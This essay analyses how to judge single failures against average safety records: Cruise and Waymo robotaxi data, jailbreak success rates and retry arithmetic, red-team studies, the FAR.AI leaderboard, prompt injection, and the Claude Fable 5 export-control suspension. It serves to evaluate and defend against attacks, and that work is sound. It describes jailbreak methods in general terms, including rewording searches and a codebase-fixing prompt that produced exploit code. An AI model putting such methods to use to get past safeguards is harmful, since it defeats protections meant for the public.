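The hundred cars would have to drive for about 500 years to show a 20% lower death rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them. Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure much sooner.

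### Cruise, Waymo and the limits of an average

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024.

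This collision proved little about Cruise's crash rate. Waymo, a competitor, uses a benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco of 0.44 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about two such crashes over five million miles, roughly the driverless distance Cruise had reported.

The decision to pull over was more damaging evidence than the collision. Even an attentive driver might have hit the woman, but a driver who knew that someone was under the car would not have driven on. All of Cruise's cars ran the same software, so any of them might have done the same in a similar collision, and Cruise recalled them to change the software. California also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology, including by failing to disclose the dragging at first, which Cruise disputed. The suspension was therefore partly about whether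 regulators could trust Cruise's account of its failures.

Waymo has far more miles behind it. Through March 2026 its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver, and it reports these crash rates per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% lower |
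| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% lower |

The first row implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 50. One more crash would raise the estimated rate by a third, but it could not overturn the comparison, because even the upper end of the 95% interval for four crashes is only about ten.

These are Waymo's own figures, though they rest on crash reports that regulators require and on methods published in peer-reviewed journals. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upwards because 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without the adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 73%. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

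By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles, almost the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show that self-driving cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. But their figure applies only if nobody dies during those miles, and it uses the death rate for all American roads. Waymo's headline figures also combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether its cars cause fewer deaths.

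US regulators investigated Waymo over specific incidents despite its good average safety record, though the company kept operating throughout. In October 2025, the US road-safety agency opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus, and in December the company recalled its software over the problem. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that the cars had continued to pass its buses after an earlier software update. In January 2026, the agency opened another investigation after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries.

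The school-bus fault would barely have shown up in the table above, because a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash rate. The fault was still systematic, and it put schoolchildren in particular at risk.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a good average does not excuse an avoidable failure. A human driver who runs a red light and injures someone is still to blame, even after twenty years of careful driving, and Koopman thinks a company's software should have to meet the same standard of care toward other people. He also warns that a lower total of harm can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Pedestrians would have reason to object to a car that killed more of them, even if it saved enough passengers to look good on average.

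People who count lives saved reply that delay also leads to injuries and deaths. Kalra and Paddock point out that if a test fails to show that driverless cars are safer, human drivers will go on causing crashes that the cars could have prevented. When its fleet was driving over four million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. On that estimate, stopping the fleet for eight weeks to fix a fault would lead to about seven more serious-injury crashes, assuming that human drivers took over all the trips. So far, Waymo's figures don't show risk shifting onto pedestrians. Its cars had six crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 81 that the benchmark predicts, although such broad categories could hide a problem that affects only schoolchildren.

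Koopman's argument is strongest on repairs. Once Waymo knew that its cars passed stopped school buses, its low crash rate was no reason to leave the fault in place. The lives-saved argument is stronger on whether to stop the fleet until the fault is fixed, because the answer depends on how passengers would travel instead. Passengers who couldn't fly on a 737 MAX could take an airliner without the fault, but many robotaxi passengers would travel with a human driver, which Waymo's figures suggest is more dangerous.

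### Questions to ask of an accidental AI failure

Imagine that a company sells an AI agent that tidies up customers' computers, and the agent deletes a folder of customer records. After checking that the failure was not strategic, the company should look for the cause. Suppose engineers discover that the agent sometimes misreads a space in a folder's name as the end of the name, and so deletes the wrong folder. They reproduce the error and find that it occurs in about one in ten clean-ups that involve a name with a space. If they couldn't find the cause, they would have to rely on the overall failure rate, which would be very uncertain after only one failure.

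They should also ask whether every copy of the agent shares the fault. If a damaged disk had corrupted the folder name, they could replace the disk without changing anything for other customers. But every copy uses the same model, so restarting the agent or moving it to another computer will not help. The company needs to change the model or the software around it, then test the change on many folder names, not just the one that caused the accident.

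How urgent the change is depends on how often the conditions arise and for whom. If the agent does 10,000 clean-ups a day and 50 involve a folder name with a space, it will delete about five wrong folders a day, a failure rate of 0.05%. But if 40 of those 50 clean-ups belong to one customer, who puts spaces in every folder name and orders no other clean-ups, that customer loses about four folders a day, a failure rate of 10%. Everyone else together loses about one folder in 9,960 clean-ups. The company could truthfully publish the 0.05% figure, but it would be as little use to that customer as Intel's 27,000-year figure was to someone whose spreadsheet contained a dangerous pair of numbers.

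Whether the company should switch off deletion during the repair depends largely on whether it can undo the harm. If the agent moves folders to a recycle bin for 30 days, five mistakes a day are a nuisance, and the company can warn its customers and keep the service running. If deletion is permanent, then after the first accident the company should require a person to approve every deletion, even before its engineers know the cause. Customers would lose some time on approvals, but some would lose their records if the company waited for a better estimate of the failure rate.

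## Judging one successful attack by a person

A person who gets past a safeguard on purpose can try again at once and tell others how to do it, unlike an agent that deletes the wrong folder by accident. To judge such an attack, a company needs to know the success rate per attempt, how many attempts an attacker can make, and how much the attacker gains from a success.

### Trying again

Suppose each attempt gets past the chemistry filter with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

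1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 99.3% chance of at least one success.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39% |

If the company cuts its filter's failure rate to a tenth, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This is a much bigger obstacle for someone who types every request by hand than for someone with a script. The company may gain more by limiting attempts. If it closes an account after five blocked requests, an attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt has a 4.9% chance of success per account and needs 20 accounts to make 100 attempts.

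Real attempts are not independent. Suppose one wording in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, so the average success rate is 1%. Someone who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, while someone who picks a new wording at random each time has a 63% chance. Whenever some wordings work better than others, repeating a randomly chosen one is less likely to succeed than the formula predicts. But an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and once they find a wording that always works, they can keep using it until the company repairs the filter.

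### Forecasting from a small test

A developer usually tests a model on a few thousand requests at most and then releases it to people who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict from the small test what would happen at the larger scale. Like Nazeri and colleagues, they give each request its own probability pᵢ of a harmful answer. If people send n different requests once each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

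1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure is 63% if 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing one, or if a single request has a 63% chance and the rest have none. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few worst requests, which a small test will probably miss. But they also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request is especially dangerous.

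The method relies on the fact that a model can have a measurable probability of giving a harmful answer to a request it refused during the test. Testers can estimate this probability by sampling many answers, or calculate directly how likely the model was to write a particular harmful sentence. They then look at how the probability rises among the worst requests. In most of the experiments, the negative logarithm of the probability shrank by a roughly constant factor each time the number of requests grew tenfold.

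Suppose that the worst request in 100 typically has a one-in-a-million probability of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst request in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. The developer can make this forecast before seeing any harmful answers.

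To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to forecast the worst probability among up to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that extrapolated from the average request was too low 72% of the time. That is useful progress, but a factor of ten is a wide margin when people can try again. If the forecast is 1% and the truth is 10%, someone who repeats the worst request 100 times is almost certain to succeed, but would have a 63% chance if the forecast were right.

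The forecasts also assume that people will keep sending the kind of requests in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their requests in response to the model, and their largest forecasts covered 1,000 times as many requests as the test. They also see a weakness in searching hard for a failure instead. The tester may find one that is too rare to come up in practice, or may search in the wrong place and miss a common one.

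### 91.5% resisted and 1,315 harmful answers

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, June 2026), a red-team study later extended to a newer model, reports results that sound reassuring or alarming depending on which number one quotes. Franco tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful aims. Another AI model carried out the attacks without help from a human expert. Some attacks searched through many rewordings and pursued the promising ones. Others rewrote a single request after each refusal, made one attempt at persuasion, or disguised the request in a fixed way, such as with a code. Five judge models from five companies assessed the apparent successes, and Franco counted an answer as harmful if at least four of them agreed.

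The most effective attack against Opus 4.8 was the search through many rewordings, which succeeded for 667 of the 7,826 aims, or 8.5%. By the study's own counts, the model therefore resisted 91.5% of these attacks, although Franco's conclusion gives 89%. All the attacks together produced 1,315 confirmed harmful answers from the model.

The 91.5% resistance rate depends on the choice of attack. Franco made 66,954 attempts against Opus 4.8, and nearly 47,000 of them used fixed disguises, which almost never worked. The model resisted 98% of all attempts. A developer could truthfully quote either figure. Each search counts as one attempt although it involves several messages, so the 8.5% success rate is per search, not per message.

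These rates are most useful for comparing models under the same attacks:

| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through rewordings | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One attempt at persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both attacks, at least four judges agree | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Both attacks, all five judges agree | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Both attacks, at least one judge says harmful | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |

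The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst on the main measure, so a company can't assume that last year's test still applies after an upgrade. But Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the gap. Much of Fable 5's advantage under search came from not answering. It replied to only 56% of the attempts in the two attacks, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When the models replied, the search succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7% and 10.1%.

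A single harmful answer is enough to refute the claim that Opus 4.8 never gives one. The 1,315 that Franco found are more useful as evidence that the problem is widespread. They cover all ten of the study's categories of harm, so Anthropic could not solve the problem by blocking one wording. But the count doesn't measure the number of separate flaws, since several attacks may have succeeded for the same aim. It also depends on the size of the study, and Franco would probably have found about twice as many harmful answers with twice as many aims.

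Franco argues that at millions of interactions a day, success rates like these mean a steady stream of harmful outputs. That depends on how many of the interactions are attacks. If a service handles a million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is a search of this kind, eight or nine of the 100 daily attacks will succeed. If only one in a million is, an attack will succeed about once every 12 days. This share cannot be estimated from the study. The study also tested the models without the filters and monitoring that developers add to public services, which would lower the success rates.

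An attacker with a single aim would gain less from persistence than the formula predicts. Against Fable 5, just over half of the successful searches succeeded at the first of three steps, compared with the roughly one third expected if success were equally likely at each step. Attacks on easy aims succeed early, so the aims left for later steps are harder. An attacker who would settle for any of several harmful answers has better odds. With ten unrelated aims and an 8.5% chance for each, they would have a 59% chance of at least one success.

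### Agreeing on what counts as a success

The success rate against Opus 4.8 is 1.4% if all five judges must agree and 10.4% if one is enough. On the most lenient count, Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.1 looks like the weakest model. Such disagreement hardly arose in earlier research on image classifiers, where an attack succeeded if the classifier called a cat a dog. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models have made success much harder to define. Non-experts struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work, and automated judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success.

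Rando and colleagues add that an attack on the model may also make the judge label a harmful answer as harmless. A defence that uses the judge scoring it as a filter, and blocks every answer the judge flags, will get a perfect score even if the judge misses half of the harmful answers. Because companies update their models without announcing it, an investigator who can't reproduce an attack may be testing a different version.

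In Franco's manual checks, roughly a fifth of the confirmed answers began with a refusal or a defensive or educational framing, but these usually went on to give the harmful content anyway. Anyone judging a single reported jailbreak should therefore read the whole answer, and ask an expert if its danger depends on technical details.

Rando and colleagues also mention an opposing view, that a combination of defences might be enough even if it only lowers the probability of harm. Whether such defences are enough depends heavily on who attacks the system and why.

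### The attackers who turn up

Much of the research on attacks has assumed a kind of attacker that nobody has seen in practice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defending classifiers used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly, often too little for a person to notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to obey this restriction and found no convincing example.

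Researchers often justified the rules with the example of someone who alters a stop sign so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is much easier. It takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs.

The example weakens the case for treating every subtle attack as a disaster, but it should not reassure defenders, because real attackers have more options than the researchers allowed them. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright detectors. Their viewers can see the changes and don't mind. A detector that resists invisible changes could still miss all of these streams.

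In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers do. Computing gradients, which is common in research attacks, means calculating how each small change to an input would affect the model's output. The researchers found no incident in a public database of AI incidents that came from such an attack. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages that a security company's detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Among the rest, the pages they studied closely used tricks that security researchers had known for decades.

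This evidence would not include a really good attack, which would make the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless and so keep the page out of the uncertain cases. In the slides for their 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

The slides also show why the number of attempts is a poor measure of effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team was the first to submit its solution, and the winners were the last. A claim about an attacker's budget that counted only queries would leave out the hours of skilled work that went into each one.

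Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers also tend to study models in isolation, whereas companies use them as parts of larger systems. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, and the first are meant to stop attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts. The system also takes time to reach a verdict, so spammers can't immediately see which messages got through, which makes it harder for them to learn from failure.

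Even an attack that works may not be worth carrying out. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley argue that most internet users seem to escape harm each year, although many protect themselves badly, because an attacker who targets millions of people must profit on average. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account. But suppose it costs $1 to find out each dog's name, and one name in 1,000 opens an account containing $500. The attacker then spends $1,000 to steal $500. This argument also helps explain why attackers exploit only a small share of known software flaws.

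The argument is weaker when attacking more targets takes little extra effort. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* calls such attacks scalable and contrasts them with attacks that take effort for each victim. A jailbreak that took skilled work to find becomes scalable once someone publishes it.

An expected financial loss also won't deter someone who wants a chemical weapon. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, accepts that defending against every attack is appropriate when a system needs very high security, but he objects to applying the same standard to ordinary internet crime. The economic argument is therefore a good guide to how many people will try to make money by attacking the chemistry filter, but not to whether one determined person will try to do serious harm.

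### When 99% is a failing grade

Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, argues that 99% is a failing grade in security. A student who gets 99% in an exam has done very well, but an attacker, unlike an examiner, looks for the one attack that works and then uses it repeatedly.

Prompt injection, which hides hostile instructions in something like an email or a web page, is a good test of this argument because it is easy to repeat. The same text can go on thousands of pages with little extra effort. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a site's owners and contributors can plant such instructions, as well as outside attackers. Nasr and colleagues showed that published success rates for these attacks can also rise abruptly once someone attacks in earnest.

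So far, though, most prompt injections on the public web seem amateurish. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a web archive with two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. Google searched for familiar injection phrases, sorted the results with its Gemini model, and had people check them. Most of the instructions it found were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these seemed to be mostly experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

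The same search partly supports Willison. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, it would triple in a year. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because AI agents can now do more for whoever controls them and attackers can automate their work. Its search also left out most social media and could miss instructions with unusual wording, which a skilled attacker would probably use.

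Attackers can move quickly against valuable targets. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of decoy AI services that the security company set up to attract attacks. The attacks began almost immediately, and some used software flaws made public less than a day earlier. Some attackers tried to take over the decoys to run their own models at someone else's expense. Zenity has a commercial interest in such findings, and most of its examples involve ordinary flaws in the software around a model. The findings are evidence of how fast attackers adapt, but they don't show how often prompt injection works.

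The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to plan for some prompt injections to succeed. The advice appears in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, one of the centre's technical directors. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form, and the database carries them out. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the user's text separately from the commands. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Training and special markers can make attacks harder, but David C thinks developers may never be able to rule them out.

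He expects the history of SQL injection to repeat itself if developers ignore the problem. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Better habits spread only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks.

David C therefore wants organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk they can reduce but not eliminate. If a system can't tolerate that risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. Much of his advice is about limiting the damage. An assistant that reads a stranger's email should have no more power than the stranger would, and ordinary software should enforce the limit, since another model could also be fooled. He also recommends monitoring for failed actions, because attackers will probably need several tries and each failure is a chance to notice them. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker will fail 99 times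 on average before the first success.

Suppose a company's email assistant follows hidden instructions in 0.1% of hostile messages. An attacker who sends 5,000 messages over a few months has a 99.3% chance of at least one success. If the assistant can only write summaries, a successful attack shows an employee a false summary, and the company can warn its staff and keep using the assistant. If the assistant can also pay invoices, the company should assume that someone will eventually steal money through it. One documented success is then reason enough to require a person to approve payments. Reducing the rate to 0.01% would not change that decision, because the attacker could have about the same chance of success by sending ten times as many messages.

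## Grading an attack by severity, and the Claude Fable 5 case

The same hidden instruction can make an email assistant write a false summary or pay a false invoice, and paying the invoice is far worse. That difference suggests a position between the worst-case and failure-rate readings. Every successful attack counts against a safety method, but how much depends on the resources the attacker needed and what the attacker gained.

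### Measuring effort instead of time

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Bev Littlewood and colleagues suggested measuring security by the effort attackers spend before they get in. Reliability engineers often measure how long a system runs before it fails, but time is a poor measure of security because even a very weak system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it.

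Suppose testers need 40 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak for the chemistry filter, and each further hour is as likely to succeed as the last. The chance of success within h hours is then 1 − e^(−h/40). Someone with ten hours has a 22% chance. If 20 people spend ten hours each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. So an average of 40 hours is little protection against many people who each have much less time.

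An expert can also do more in an hour than a novice can. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, accounts for this by rating an attack's "attack potential". Evaluators give points for the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to it that the attack requires, then add them up.

AI testers have mostly measured attacks by the hours of effort involved. The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks* describes a test from early 2025 in which an Anthropic filter withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by about 183 people. They averaged about 16 hours each, so the total is better evidence about many short efforts than about one team working for months.

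FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, instead ranks four leading models by how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. It launched this ranking, the AI Security Leaderboard, in July 2026 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI reports that the testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biological weapons or hacking.

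| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

On Grok, about 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert-guided ones were universal jailbreaks. The effort needed to find one therefore depends heavily on who is searching, even with the same model and list of techniques.

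Even if the failed search on the two unbroken models cost $14,200, the average search could still cost less. If success arrives at random, the arithmetic is the same as for the chemistry filter's test without failures. We can then say with 95% confidence only that this kind of attack costs more than about a third of that sum, or $4,700, on average. That is still about 80 times the cost for Grok.

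The result also can't rule out easier attacks of another kind. FAR.AI used only public techniques, which the developers could also study, and it calls its accompanying standard for safeguards "a floor, not a ceiling". Nasr and colleagues had already shown that defences that withstood old attacks could quickly fall to new ones. A search for universal jailbreaks will also miss an attack that unlocks a single behaviour. Other testers may keep trying for longer. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the security company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

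Seven weeks before FAR.AI published its results, researchers at Amazon had already bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government had responded with an order that took the model offline worldwide.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers.

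On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, the company had to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

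The order followed a report by the Amazon researchers. By Anthropic's account, their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It calls the vulnerabilities minor and previously known but does not mention the demonstration code, which Anthropic described on 30 June.

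The government explained little. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the national security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. He did not say there what the danger had been.

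David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government acted, according to the title of a Tom's Hardware report listed in *Fable 5 is back* (2026). Anthropic did not respond to that claim in its post of 30 June. If Sacks is right, the government may have been reacting to the refusal as much as to the jailbreak.

The terms of the order are also puzzling. It barred foreign nationals, though an American could have used the same jailbreak prompt. Mythos 5 already lacked many of the safeguards that the jailbreak got around. Officials may have worried more about the underlying model than about this prompt. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* mentions that the National Security Agency had used Mythos to break into classified systems within hours. That would make officials nervous about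 any route to the same abilities, but it would not show that the Amazon researchers had found one.

### Is a narrow jailbreak a reason for a recall?

Anthropic argued on 12 June that finding a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It suspected that no developer could yet make a model resist every jailbreak. Recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

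The premise has some theoretical support. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible hostile prompt. But the proof doesn't show how much effort the next successful prompt will take, which is what matters for a safeguard meant to make attacks difficult.

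One narrow jailbreak does not refute Anthropic's claims, because Anthropic had not promised to stop every jailbreak. It says it warned users of this at launch, and that it aimed to keep easy jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very hard to develop, and use monitoring to catch attacks that succeed.

The argument is weaker against a short suspension. On 12 June, the government knew of a successful bypass three days after launch, on a model with unusually dangerous abilities behind its safeguards. It might reasonably have wanted a few days to learn whether the method worked on harder targets. The FAA treated requiring a repair and grounding an aircraft as separate decisions, and a regulator could likewise suspend a model briefly without judging it unfit for sale. But to justify a 19-day suspension, the government should have explained what it was trying to find out and what result would end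 it.

Anthropic's most important evidence is its check of weaker models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on writing the demonstration code could do so, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model. If that is right, an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

The check is less convincing because Anthropic's post doesn't say how much help the weaker models had or how many attempts they needed. Finding a flaw in a large codebase is much harder than recognising it after someone has pointed to the right file. More importantly, the check covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. If the same prompt, applied to the code of a popular web browser, had led Fable 5 to a flaw that no other public model could find, the weaker models would still have passed Anthropic's test on the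 original examples. So even if the test shows that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing special, someone else might have done so with their method.

Anthropic classed the jailbreak as minor. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through, and it calls this extra blocking a safety margin. In its view, the jailbreak unlocked only requests within that margin, whereas a narrow harmful jailbreak would have unlocked a specific dangerous behaviour.

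The demonstration code makes that classification debatable. Anthropic's July list of what the classifiers should block put exploit development under "high-risk dual use", well above the harmless requests in the margin. A critic could argue that the jailbreak did unlock something Anthropic wanted to block. Anthropic's best answer is that this exploit was easy to produce with other tools, so the argument again depends on the weaker-model check.

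Much of the case relies on Anthropic's own account, although some outsiders have looked at parts of it. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, but acknowledged knowing very little about the specifics. Resilient Cyber mentions that Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, had discussed on a podcast her review of parts of the Amazon report.

| Claim | Evidence other than Anthropic's word |
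|---|---|
| Weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same code | Techzine accepts it, without tests of its own |
| The new classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases | Resilient Cyber credits US government testers with confirming the figure, but Anthropic claims only that they tested the safeguards and found them very strong |
| Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June | FAR.AI found none in its July test, with public techniques and after the new classifier was in place |

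The government testers in the second row work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended. A detailed account from CAISI would be the most useful evidence for settling the matter, because the department imposed the controls and CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the repair.

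### The cost of the repair

Anthropic trained the new classifier in about two weeks. It admits that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but its post gives no figure for these false alarms. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that some users complained within days about blocked basic biology questions and tighter limits on coding. The Resilient Cyber article describes a similar problem, in which its author triggered the classifier by asking Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks.

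Even a small rate of false alarms can affect many people, because harmless requests far outnumber attacks. Suppose developers send a million coding requests a day, ten of which use the Amazon method. If the new classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it interrupts about 10,000 of them to stop ten attacks. That may be worthwhile if each attack could expose a flaw that only Fable 5 can find, but not if any cheap model could have found the same flaws.

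When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead. By Anthropic's account, Opus 4.8 could also find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration code, so the repair may do very little against an attacker who only wants those results. It makes more sense as protection against someone using the Amazon method on harder targets, where Fable 5 might succeed and Opus 4.8 would not. The decision to repair the jailbreak suggests that Anthropic saw at least some chance of the method leading to something worse, although the company also had to satisfy a government.

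### Scoring the Amazon jailbreak

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the two sides had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed one in July, with help from partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A scorer rates four things and adds up the results:

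- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn of it.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum level, which the scorer may raise but not lower. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and an example of a database attack taken from common tutorials is CJS-0.

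The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it covers almost the same four factors but scores each from zero to three. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised people not to rely on the framework before then.

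The Amazon jailbreak can be scored on both, using the public descriptions of it:

| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, if weaker models can do the same | 0, for the same reason |
| Breadth or scope | Above 0, because it exposed several flaws | 1 or 2, because it worked on several flaws but not on unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation or deployment | Fairly high, because a simple request was enough | 1 or 2, because the request was simple but the result was not a complete automated attack |
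| Discoverability | Highest, once the press had described the method | 3, for the same reason |
| Result | CJS-0 | No gain over existing tools, so ordinary security practices apply |

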